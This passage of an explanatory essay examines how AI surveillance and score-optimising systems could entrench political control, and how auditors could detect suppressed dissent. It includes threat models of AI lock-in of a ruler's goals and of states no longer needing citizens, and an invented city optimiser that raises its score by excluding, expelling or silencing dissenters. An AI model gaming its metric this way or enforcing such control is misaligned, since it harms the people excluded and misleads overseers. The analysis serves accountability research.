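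After the "Women, Life, Freedom" protests began in 2022, Iran's government installed AI-driven street cameras to detect women who broke the dress code, but women continued to break it. Anastasopoulos and Lian write that in January 2026, millions of people in all 31 provinces joined the largest protests since the 1979 revolution. They write that the regime survived by using live ammunition and foreign militias, and that the death toll may have exceeded 30,000.

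The government had bought the cameras to enforce a dress code, so their failure to prevent an uprising is weak evidence about systems designed to predict one. The case is more useful as evidence of what a government does after surveillance fails. It also bears on the argument about security forces, because foreign fighters have fewer friends and relatives in the crowd than local soldiers do. Relying on them frees a government from some of the restraints that automated weapons would also remove.

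### The people behind the cameras

The political scientist Minxin Pei argues that reports about China's surveillance technology overlook the people who do most of the surveillance. For *Piercing the Veil of Secrecy* (2024), he studied local yearbooks, police histories and police textbooks. He notes that people can defeat advanced equipment by wearing a mask, wrapping a phone in foil or turning up the television, which leaves gaps that officers and informants have to fill.

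China's Ministry of Public Security has a special branch for domestic political spying. Pei estimates from the few local figures available that it employs 60,000 to 100,000 officers, or one for every 14,000 to 23,000 people. In 1989, East Germany's Stasi had one full-time employee for every 165 people, and the KGB had one officer for every 595. The Stasi and KGB figures include people who did other work, such as foreign intelligence, but even if only half of them spied on their own population, each agency would still have had more than ten times as many domestic spies per person as China's special branch.

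Pei attributes these low numbers mainly to the division of labour, rather than to software replacing spies. The political police handle important cases themselves and direct ordinary police stations to watch everyone else. They also recruit informants. In 2005, the branch in one district of Daqing, a city in north-eastern China, enlisted 225 secret agents and 573 people to pass on information. In 2008, police in a county in Sichuan credited informants with warning them that teachers were using the internet to organise a strike, though an internet filter might also have found the messages.

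Pei thinks the political police can do their job in fairly stable conditions. He is less sure that such a small force could manage if a weak economy led to more protests and many more people to watch. The local records he uses mostly predate large language models, which can now draft the files that officers once wrote by hand. Faster paperwork would let each officer handle more cases, but it would not help with recruiting informants or clearing protesters from a street.

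### Claims about permanent rule

In a 2005 Econlib article, the economist Bryan Caplan asked whether totalitarian governments had been short-lived by nature or by accident. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted less than 13 years because it lost a war, and a more cautious successor might avoid that mistake. Caplan considers succession the key to lasting longer. He argues that as long as free societies exist elsewhere, future leaders of a totalitarian state will come into contact with them and may lose faith in their own system.

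His later estimates, quoted in 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, depend heavily on whether those outside rivals survive. He gives a 5% chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge in the next 1,000 years and last for at least another 1,000. His estimate drops to 0.1% if the number of independent countries does not fall, and rises to 25% if it falls to one. He admits these are guesses, but the 250-fold difference shows how much of his worry concerns world government rather than surveillance.

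80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice, explains how AI might remove three of the usual threats. A state with far better AI than its rivals could defeat or intimidate them. It could use surveillance, lie detection and autonomous weapons to crush resistance at home. The ruler could instruct an AI system to keep pursuing his goals after his death. People could copy the system onto new hardware and correct any errors in the copies, so its goals never changed. 80,000 Hours cites a report by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman for a fuller discussion of whether such lock-in is feasible.

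Its rough estimate for the next century is the product of three probabilities: 25% that technology makes this possible, 25% that a leader or group tries it, and 5% that they succeed.

0.25 × 0.25 × 0.05 ≈ 0.003, or about 0.3%

80,000 Hours says it is very uncertain about all three. If the chance of success were 50%, the total would be about 3%. The estimate concerns totalitarianism, which 80,000 Hours associates with mass violence and complete submission to the state, so it is of little use for judging how long a softer system might last.

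Kulveit and colleagues describe a route to automated control that requires no ambitious dictator. Governments have had to take some account of their citizens because they need citizens' taxes, work, and service as soldiers or police. If AI took over most of this work, governments would have much less reason to do so. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government to an oil-funded state, which can buy the loyalty of the elite and the army without taxing its citizens. Companies that profited from AI could use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion, which would speed up the change.

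In the milder outcome, called "relative disempowerment", crime and petty corruption might fall, and public services and tax revenue might improve, while elections and consultations had less and less effect on decisions. Aggregate welfare metrics would record the improvements and miss the loss of influence. In the worse outcome, people could no longer count on basic freedoms or even necessities. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises scenarios of this kind and points out that they all assume uninterrupted technological progress. A long pause in that progress would give people time to notice the change and pass laws against it while governments still needed their citizens.

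These arguments rest on four assumptions, none of which today's systems fully meet:

| Assumption | Who relies on it | How things stand |
|---|---|---|
| Loyal automated enforcers | 80,000 Hours, and partly Kulveit and colleagues | Software identifies people and can restrict their movements, but people still make the arrests and do most of the shooting |
| No outside rivals | Caplan, and 80,000 Hours for world rule | Many independent states remain, several of them with advanced AI |
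| Goals that stay the same for centuries | 80,000 Hours | Small changes in training or wording can change what current models do |
| A state that no longer needs its people | Kulveit and colleagues | Pay for work has stayed at around 60% of American GDP for over a century |

Enforcement is the condition closest to being met. In Henan, an app restricted more than a thousand bank depositors by issuing red codes, without an officer having to stop each one. In an essay that Truex quotes, Amodei argues that dictators have been limited by what their human subordinates are willing to do, and that AI would remove this limit. AI would do so only if it obeyed and could use force as well as issue red codes.

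Stable goals are much further off. In Rehm's simulated fishery, agents' approval of an expulsion depended heavily on how the proposal described it. A ruler could hardly trust such agents to carry out his wishes for a century. Even if every copy of a system preserved his instruction to "keep order" exactly, the system could still drift away from his intentions. After 200 years, people may work, talk and protest in ways he never imagined, and the system would have to decide what counts as disorder.

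### Whether soft control outlasts harsh control

While things are going well, soft control gives most people little reason to protest, seldom requires police to beat their neighbours, and harms trade and foreign relations less than violent repression does. Long survival alone does not show which kind of control is more durable. The People's Action Party has governed Singapore since 1959, and the Kim family has ruled North Korea, with far more violence, since 1948.

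Several crises suggest that soft control usually needs force behind it to survive a serious challenge. Rulers in Turkey, Russia and Belarus turned to mass arrests when they felt threatened. China's government made a concession in 2022 but also detained protesters. Malaysia's ruling coalition, which had long relied on soft methods, lost an election and left office. These cases cannot prove the pattern, because force also fails, as it did in Romania, and because crises that a government avoids through quiet concessions attract less attention.

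The threat of force also affects behaviour when nobody uses force. A warning visit from a grid worker frightens a petitioner partly because she knows the police could follow. If the police refused to act, the visit would lose much of its effect. Soft control therefore seems more stable than harsh control in ordinary times, but mainly because the government doesn't have to test the loyalty of its police.

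Automation could change this in two ways. Machines could supply the force, which would require weapons and a degree of obedience that no government is known to have. Or better sorting could confine the harm to a small group, so that most people never have a reason to protest. The second method needs much less technology, and it could keep the city's 30,000 dissenters under control for decades. But it would do little to protect the government if the economy collapsed, because the other 970,000 residents would then have a grievance of their own.

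## Measurements that would reveal suppressed dissent

If the invented city's 30,000 dissenters disappear from its satisfaction survey, an outsider can still look for them in other records. The right check depends on how they disappeared:

| How harm or dissent drops out of the figures | Check | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| Removal | Reconcile the population, and keep scoring everyone who lived there at the start | Births, deaths, arrivals and departures, and a way to reach people who left |
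| Reclassification | Have outsiders re-judge a random sample of exclusions | The original wording of every complaint, including the excluded ones |
| Concealment | Submit test complaints and trace them | Access to what each higher office received |
| Silence | Track response rates by group, and compare official complaints with those made elsewhere | Facts about the people who did not answer, and an independent channel |
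| Gains for everyone else | Report each group separately | Group membership, which can be dangerous to record |

### Accounting for everyone

Suppose the city starts the year with a million residents and records 9,000 births, 20,000 arrivals, 8,000 deaths and 21,000 departures. Its population at the end of the year should be:

1,000,000 + 9,000 + 20,000 − 8,000 − 21,000 = 1,000,000

If the register shows 970,000 people instead of the expected 1,000,000, officials need to account for the missing 30,000. Even well-run registers rarely balance exactly, because people move without telling anyone and offices enter records late, so an auditor should compare the gap with those of earlier years. If the gap is usually about 2,000, then 30,000 needs investigating, but the removal of a few hundred people would not stand out.

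Officials could make the totals add up by recording all 30,000 as ordinary departures. Departures would then jump from 21,000 to 51,000, so the auditor should check each entry as well as the total. She should also compare the register with the survey's list of addresses, because prisoners may stay on the register even though household surveys never reach them. This arithmetic cannot show whether people left by choice. A signed form may not settle that question either, as the dispute over Bhutan's refugees showed.

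The city can learn more if it keeps scoring everyone who lived there at the start, including those who have left. Suppose the 30,000 who left now score 10, while the other 970,000 still score 70. The original million average 0.97 × 70 + 0.03 × 10 = 68.2, down from 68.8, although the mean for current residents has risen to 70.0. If those who left had instead found good jobs abroad and now scored 80, the original million would average 70.3. The residents' mean is 70.0 in both cases, so it doesn't show whether people left happily or were expelled.

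To do this, a survey institute would choose a sample before anyone left, keep several contacts for each person and interview the same people every year. It would report deaths separately, because the dead have no current satisfaction to average. The method fails if people who fled cannot be found or are too frightened to answer. If the institute reaches none of the 30,000, their mean could be anywhere from 0 to 100, which puts the mean for the original million between 67.9 and 70.9. Reporting that range is more honest than reporting 70.0, although the range is too wide to show whether satisfaction fell.

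### Estimating how many people are on no list

Sometimes only partial lists of victims exist, with no register to reconcile. Capture-recapture, a method biologists use to count fish, estimates how many victims are missing from every list.

Suppose two organisations have each listed people detained in the city. One list has 600 names and the other 500, and 200 names appear on both. The first list therefore contains 200 of the second list's 500 names, or 40%. If it also contains 40% of all detainees, the total is:

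600 ÷ 0.4 = 1,500

Together the lists name 600 + 500 − 200 = 900 different people, so an estimated 600 are on neither.

This works only if appearing on one list does not make a person more or less likely to appear on the other. If one lawyer refers her clients to both organisations, the overlap will be too large and the estimate too low. An overlap of 300, for example, would give an estimate of only 1,000. The estimate will be too high if clerks spell names differently and researchers miss some matches. An overlap of 150 would give 2,000. With three or more lists, statisticians can estimate some of the links between them, but they may still miss people who were too frightened to contact anyone.

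Peru's Truth and Reconciliation Commission used a version of this method in 2003 to estimate how many people had died between 1980 and 2000 in the conflict between the state and insurgents, chiefly the Maoist group Shining Path. The statistician Patrick Ball and his colleagues compared several lists, which together named about 24,000 victims, and estimated that 69,280 people had died, with a 95% range of 61,007 to 77,552. On that estimate, about two-thirds of the victims were on no list. In 2019, the economist Silvio Rendon reanalysed the data and put the total at about 48,000, which Ball and Daniel Manrique-Vallier disputed. Both totals are at least twice the number of named victims. The dead were not necessarily dissenters, but the case shows how many people can be missing from the records even after several organisations have searched for them.

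### Rechecking the labels

City officials raised their complaint resolution rate from 80% to 94% by excluding 1,500 unresolved complaints as unreasonable. The city could make this visible by publishing both rates, every exclusion, and the reason for it.

Outsiders could then test the reasons for the exclusions. They would mix a random sample of 200 of the 1,500 excluded complaints with 200 that officials did count, and judge each one without knowing how officials had treated it. If they decide that 60 of the 200 exclusions were wrong, the error rate is 30%, with a margin of error of about 6 points, so officials probably excluded about 450 complaints wrongly. Putting those back gives a resolution rate of 8,000 ÷ 8,950, or 89%. The reviewers should also check whether the wrong exclusions are mostly complaints against officials.

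Reviewers looking for suppressed dissent need the callers' own words. If a clerk has rewritten "officials threatened me" as "question about relocation", anyone who reads only the clerk's summary will miss the threat. Records can also be too vague to check. American police who search the licence-plate records collected by the company Flock Safety have to log their purpose, but Sania and colleagues cite investigations that found the entries were often too vague for effective audits.

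A critic's conviction for tax evasion is harder to identify as suppression, because the critic may be guilty. A researcher could compare how often the authorities prosecute critics and similar people who keep quiet. Suppose the authorities charge 10 of 200 outspoken business owners and 10 of 2,000 quiet ones with similar incomes. The outspoken owners are ten times as likely to face charges, which suggests selective enforcement even if all 20 are guilty. The comparison would not prove it, because outspoken people might also take more risks with their taxes.

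### Sending complaints on purpose

To test for concealment, an auditor can write complaints and submit them through the usual channels. She might write them in pairs of the same length and tone, one about a blocked drain and one about a demand for a bribe. She then records whether each complaint receives a reply, enters the register under the right label, reaches the next office and appears in the summary for the capital. With 100 complaints of each kind, she could easily detect an office that forwarded 95% of the drain complaints but only 70% of the bribery complaints.

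Researchers have carried out the first part of such a test in China. In 2014, Greg Distelhorst and Yue Hou reported that local officials were 33% less likely to help people who wrote to them under Muslim-sounding names. In an experiment published in 2016, Jidong Chen, Jennifer Pan and Yiqing Xu sent requests to 2,103 county governments, and about a third replied. Counties were considerably more responsive if the writer threatened collective action or a complaint to higher officials.

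These studies measured the replies citizens received, not how far up their messages went. To trace a complaint upwards, an auditor needs someone at the top to show her what arrived. This makes the method more useful to a leader who suspects his subordinates than to citizens who distrust the leadership.

Officials who learn to recognise test complaints can handle them properly and go on hiding real ones. If callers have to give an identity number, the auditor cannot invent a complainant, and the police may visit a volunteer who lends her name. An invented accusation could also harm an innocent official, so the auditor should accuse nobody by name and reveal the test once it is over.

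### Listening for silence

When most of the dissenting group stopped answering the city's survey, the overall response rate barely changed, so the fall was visible only in the group's own rate. To detect this, the survey institute needs details such as neighbourhood or the previous year's answers for everyone it invited, including those who did not reply. A falling response rate does not prove fear, because people also grow tired of surveys. List experiments cannot make up for the missing replies, because they protect only people who still take part.

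The city can also compare its own figures with those of an ombudsman, a union or another channel that the scored agency does not run. If 300 residents tell the ombudsman about forced evictions in a year when the city's hotline registered five such complaints, the hotline's resolution rate means very little. The names from both channels could also serve as the two lists for a capture-recapture estimate.

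The European Union has set up outside channels of this kind for complaints about AI. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) describes two run by the European Commission's AI Office. Members of the public can use a complaints tool, but they have to identify themselves and give contact details. Engineers, contractors and other insiders can use a separate whistleblower tool to report through a secure inbox and answer follow-up questions without revealing who they are. Anonymous reports are safer for the person reporting but harder to verify or match against another list.

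### Limits on what the score can buy

Checks after the fact may come too late for people who have lost their homes or businesses, so the city could also restrict how its optimiser can raise the score.

One restriction is to let the optimiser raise the city's mean only if every group's mean stays at or above a set floor. In the invented city, the floor might be 30, the dissenting group's starting score. This floor alone does not prevent removal or silence, because a group with no members left has no mean, and the few members who still reply may go on answering 30. The simulated fishery had the same gap, since a community there could expel members and still count as intact.

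The city can close this gap by counting each lost respondent as a zero. If the group's replies fall from 18,000 to 3,000 and the remaining respondents answer 30, its score becomes 3,000 × 30 ÷ 18,000 = 5, which is below the floor. Paying the whole group to leave would give a score of 0. Of the four earlier actions, only better housing and faster permits would remain, and the optimiser would select the permits first because they cost much less.

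But a city that counts every departure as a zero has a reason to stop people leaving. It would do better to find those who left and use their real scores, keeping the zeros for people it cannot reach. Somebody also has to decide which groups get a floor. A city that protects every district and age group may still fail to protect critics, who live in all districts and are of all ages. Robust training doesn't need group labels, but it misses people who are absent from the data or hide their losses.

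The city could also treat rights as constraints, so that no gain in the score can justify breaking them. A penalty is weaker. If expelling the group adds 1.2 points and the designer subtracts half a point for it, the optimiser still gains 0.7 points. However, a constraint covers only the actions that somebody thought to list, and few people would think to list survey reminders.

The European Commission takes a similar approach in a method for EU-funded AI researchers. According to *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* (Rijo, 2026), researchers rate the likelihood and severity of harm to each right on a four-level scale. They do not use numerical scores or average across rights, so small risks to nine rights cannot dilute a grave risk to the tenth.

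People also need somewhere to appeal when the rules fail. A useful appeal body can see the data behind a decision, overturn the decision, and publish how often it does so. If it overturns 40% of the permit delays appealed to it, it has found a problem that average satisfaction scores would not show. Its figures will still leave out people who are afraid to appeal.

A person who merely approves what the software recommends adds little protection. The Israeli military says analysts check the people its Lavender system recommends as targets in Gaza, but investigative reports cited by Sania and colleagues describe analysts spending only 20 seconds on each person to verify that the target was male.

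In 2026, a European data protection authority fined an online platform for deactivating people's accounts without any human assessment when its software detected suspected fraud or low ratings. National Law Review's *Automated Decision-Making* reports that the investigation followed complaints from 171 people and that the company can still appeal. Under the data protection law the authority applied, a nominal human review would probably not have been enough.

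### The EU's ban on social scoring

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act turns one such constraint into law by banning certain kinds of social scoring. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, according to Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices*, a page from the German regulator. It covers companies as well as governments and has three conditions:

1. Somebody sells, puts into service or uses an AI system.
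2. The system evaluates or classifies people or groups over a period of time, based on their social behaviour or on known, inferred or predicted personal characteristics.
3. The resulting score leads, or could lead, to worse treatment that is unjustified, disproportionate to the behaviour, or in a context unrelated to the one the data came from.

The *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, which are not binding, include an example close to the invented city. A municipality scores residents' trustworthiness on things like late library books, rubbish left out on the wrong day and too little volunteering. It then withdraws benefits from residents with low scores or watches them more closely. Another example, in which low-scoring citizens struggle to travel, rent a flat or find a job, resembles Tirole's town with a single score for each resident. The ban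 may also cover rewards, because rewarding some people implies treating others less favourably. It still applies when a human makes the final decision, if the AI-generated score plays a sufficiently important part in that decision.

Many kinds of scoring remain legal. Lenders may score customers on their income and debts, companies may check relevant transactions for fraud, and insurers may charge more if a device in the car records speeding. Police may combine data about people's behaviour from several contexts if it is relevant to preventing or prosecuting crime and the resulting treatment is lawful and proportionate. The Act also exempts national security, which Barez and colleagues say leaves this area open to challenge and interpretation. The police and national security exceptions matter most here because a government that wanted to score dissenters would probably call them criminals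 or security threats.

If the invented city were in the EU, the ban would probably stop the city from denying benefits to residents because a system rated them as disloyal. Whether the ban would cover an optimiser that stops sending survey reminders to neighbourhoods with low scores is less clear. The ban also does not require a government to report how each group is doing.

The AI Office and national authorities began enforcing the Act on 2 August 2026, and there has been little enforcement so far. The AI Office handles general-purpose models, while national authorities are responsible for other AI systems in their countries (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). A complaint about a city's scoring system would therefore normally go to a national authority. Breaking one of the bans can cost a company up to €35 million or 7% of its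 worldwide turnover, the penalty reported for the newest ban in The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026).

Denmark's Agency for Digital Government (Digitaliseringsstyrelsen) supervises the social scoring ban there, according to its guidance, *Hovedvejledning om de forbudte former for AI-praksis efter AI-forordningens artikel 5*. In September 2026 it announced, in *Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet*, that it had completed its first inspections of prohibited AI practices. The inspections included the telemarketing industry, which has little to do with political control. There appears to be no published fine or order against anyone for social scoring.

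Welfare agencies have also faced pressure from sources other than the ban. In December 2024, before the ban applied, two members of the European Parliament asked the Commission about reports that Denmark's benefits authority used social scoring to detect fraud, and warned of discrimination and mass surveillance (Ohisalo and Søvndal, 2024, *Use of artificial intelligence and social scoring by Danish social security authority*). Sweden's social insurance agency suspended a risk profile and did not plan to resume it, according to the data protection authority's comments in Computer Weekly.

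Regulators also have to know that a system exists. Barez and colleagues note that parliamentarians learned about secret risk scoring only after leaks. Examples include the Dutch welfare fraud model SyRI and an American system for scoring air travellers.

### When data about a group endangers it

Figures broken down by group can protect people. When Amsterdam tested SlimmeCheck, a system for detecting welfare fraud, developers found that it was more likely to wrongly flag applications from people without Dutch citizenship. They could not have found this bias without information on nationality. City officials dismantled the system after a series of bias audits. It is the only one of the six systems studied by Sania and colleagues that officials formally shut down.

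The same kind of data can help an oppressor find a group. In 1942, the US Census Bureau gave the army tables showing where Japanese Americans lived, which helped the army plan their removal to internment camps. The statistician William Seltzer and the historian Margo Anderson later documented how detailed the tables were. The tables contained no names, but the army could still use them to find the right streets.

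To keep the data from anyone who could use it against respondents, an independent institute could hold the names, give analysts only numbered records, and delete the names after finishing the interviews. This protection fails if a government can seize the files or change the law that protects them. It is safer not to collect the most dangerous facts. A survey can ask everyone whether officials have delayed a permit or sent someone to their home, instead of asking who opposes the mayor.

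Statistics offices also refuse to publish figures for very small groups, such as those with fewer than 50 members. They have to apply this rule carefully, because readers may be able to work out a missing figure by subtraction. Suppose a district of 2,000 people has a mean score of 69, and its 1,980 majority residents have a mean of 69.4. The unpublished mean for the other 20 is (2,000 × 69 − 1,980 × 69.4) ÷ 20 = 29.4. The rule also hides harm. If the city's 30,000 dissenters are spread evenly over 1,000 neighbourhoods, each neighbourhood has 30 of them, and the city can't publish a figure for them in any neighbourhood. It could still publish one figure for the whole group.

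Differential privacy offers a more precise guarantee by adding random noise to published figures. A method is differentially private if changing one person's record in any dataset shifts the probability of any given result by at most a factor of *e*^*ε*. With *ε* = 0.1 the factor is about 1.1, so a published figure reveals very little about whether any one person gave a low answer.

For the mean of *n* scores between 0 and 100, where *n* is public, a common method adds noise with a 95% margin of about 300 ÷ (*n* × *ε*) points:

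| People in the group's figure | Margin from noise, *ε* = 0.1 | Margin from noise, *ε* = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 0.1 points | 0.01 points |
| 1,000 | 3 points | 0.3 points |
| 100 | 30 points | 3 points |
| 30 | 100 points | 10 points |

The noise is negligible if all 30,000 dissenters answer. But a survey of 1,000 residents would include only about 30 dissenters, and the stronger protection would make the figure for dissenters useless. The weaker protection would add 10 points to a margin of error that is already about 7. Each additional figure the city publishes also weakens the overall privacy guarantee unless the city adds more noise.

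Even perfect differential privacy protects individuals, not groups. If the published data show that one neighbourhood is full of angry people, the police can send officers there without knowing anyone's answers. Barez and colleagues add that the method does not prevent coercion such as compulsory cameras, and that an adversary can combine published figures with other data. How much detail to publish therefore depends partly on who will read it. A city with independent courts can safely publish more detail than one where the police can use the figures as they like.

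### Who controls the checker

All of these checks work only if somebody can find a problem and report it. If the ruler appoints the statistician, the ombudsman and the judge, he can balance the register, approve the exclusions and give the appeal body nothing to overturn. Soviet officials changed who was in psychiatric hospitals before the American delegation arrived, and Zhengzhou's own disciplinary authorities investigated the city's red health codes. Barez and colleagues note that even British and French laws on bulk interception have kept oversight bodies from inspecting the raw data.

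An outsider then has to rely on evidence the ruler does not control, such as night-time lights, interviews with people who have left, and lists kept abroad. Such evidence exposed the scale of the camps in Xinjiang, but it is much less likely to reveal that the shopkeeper's licence took six months to renew.
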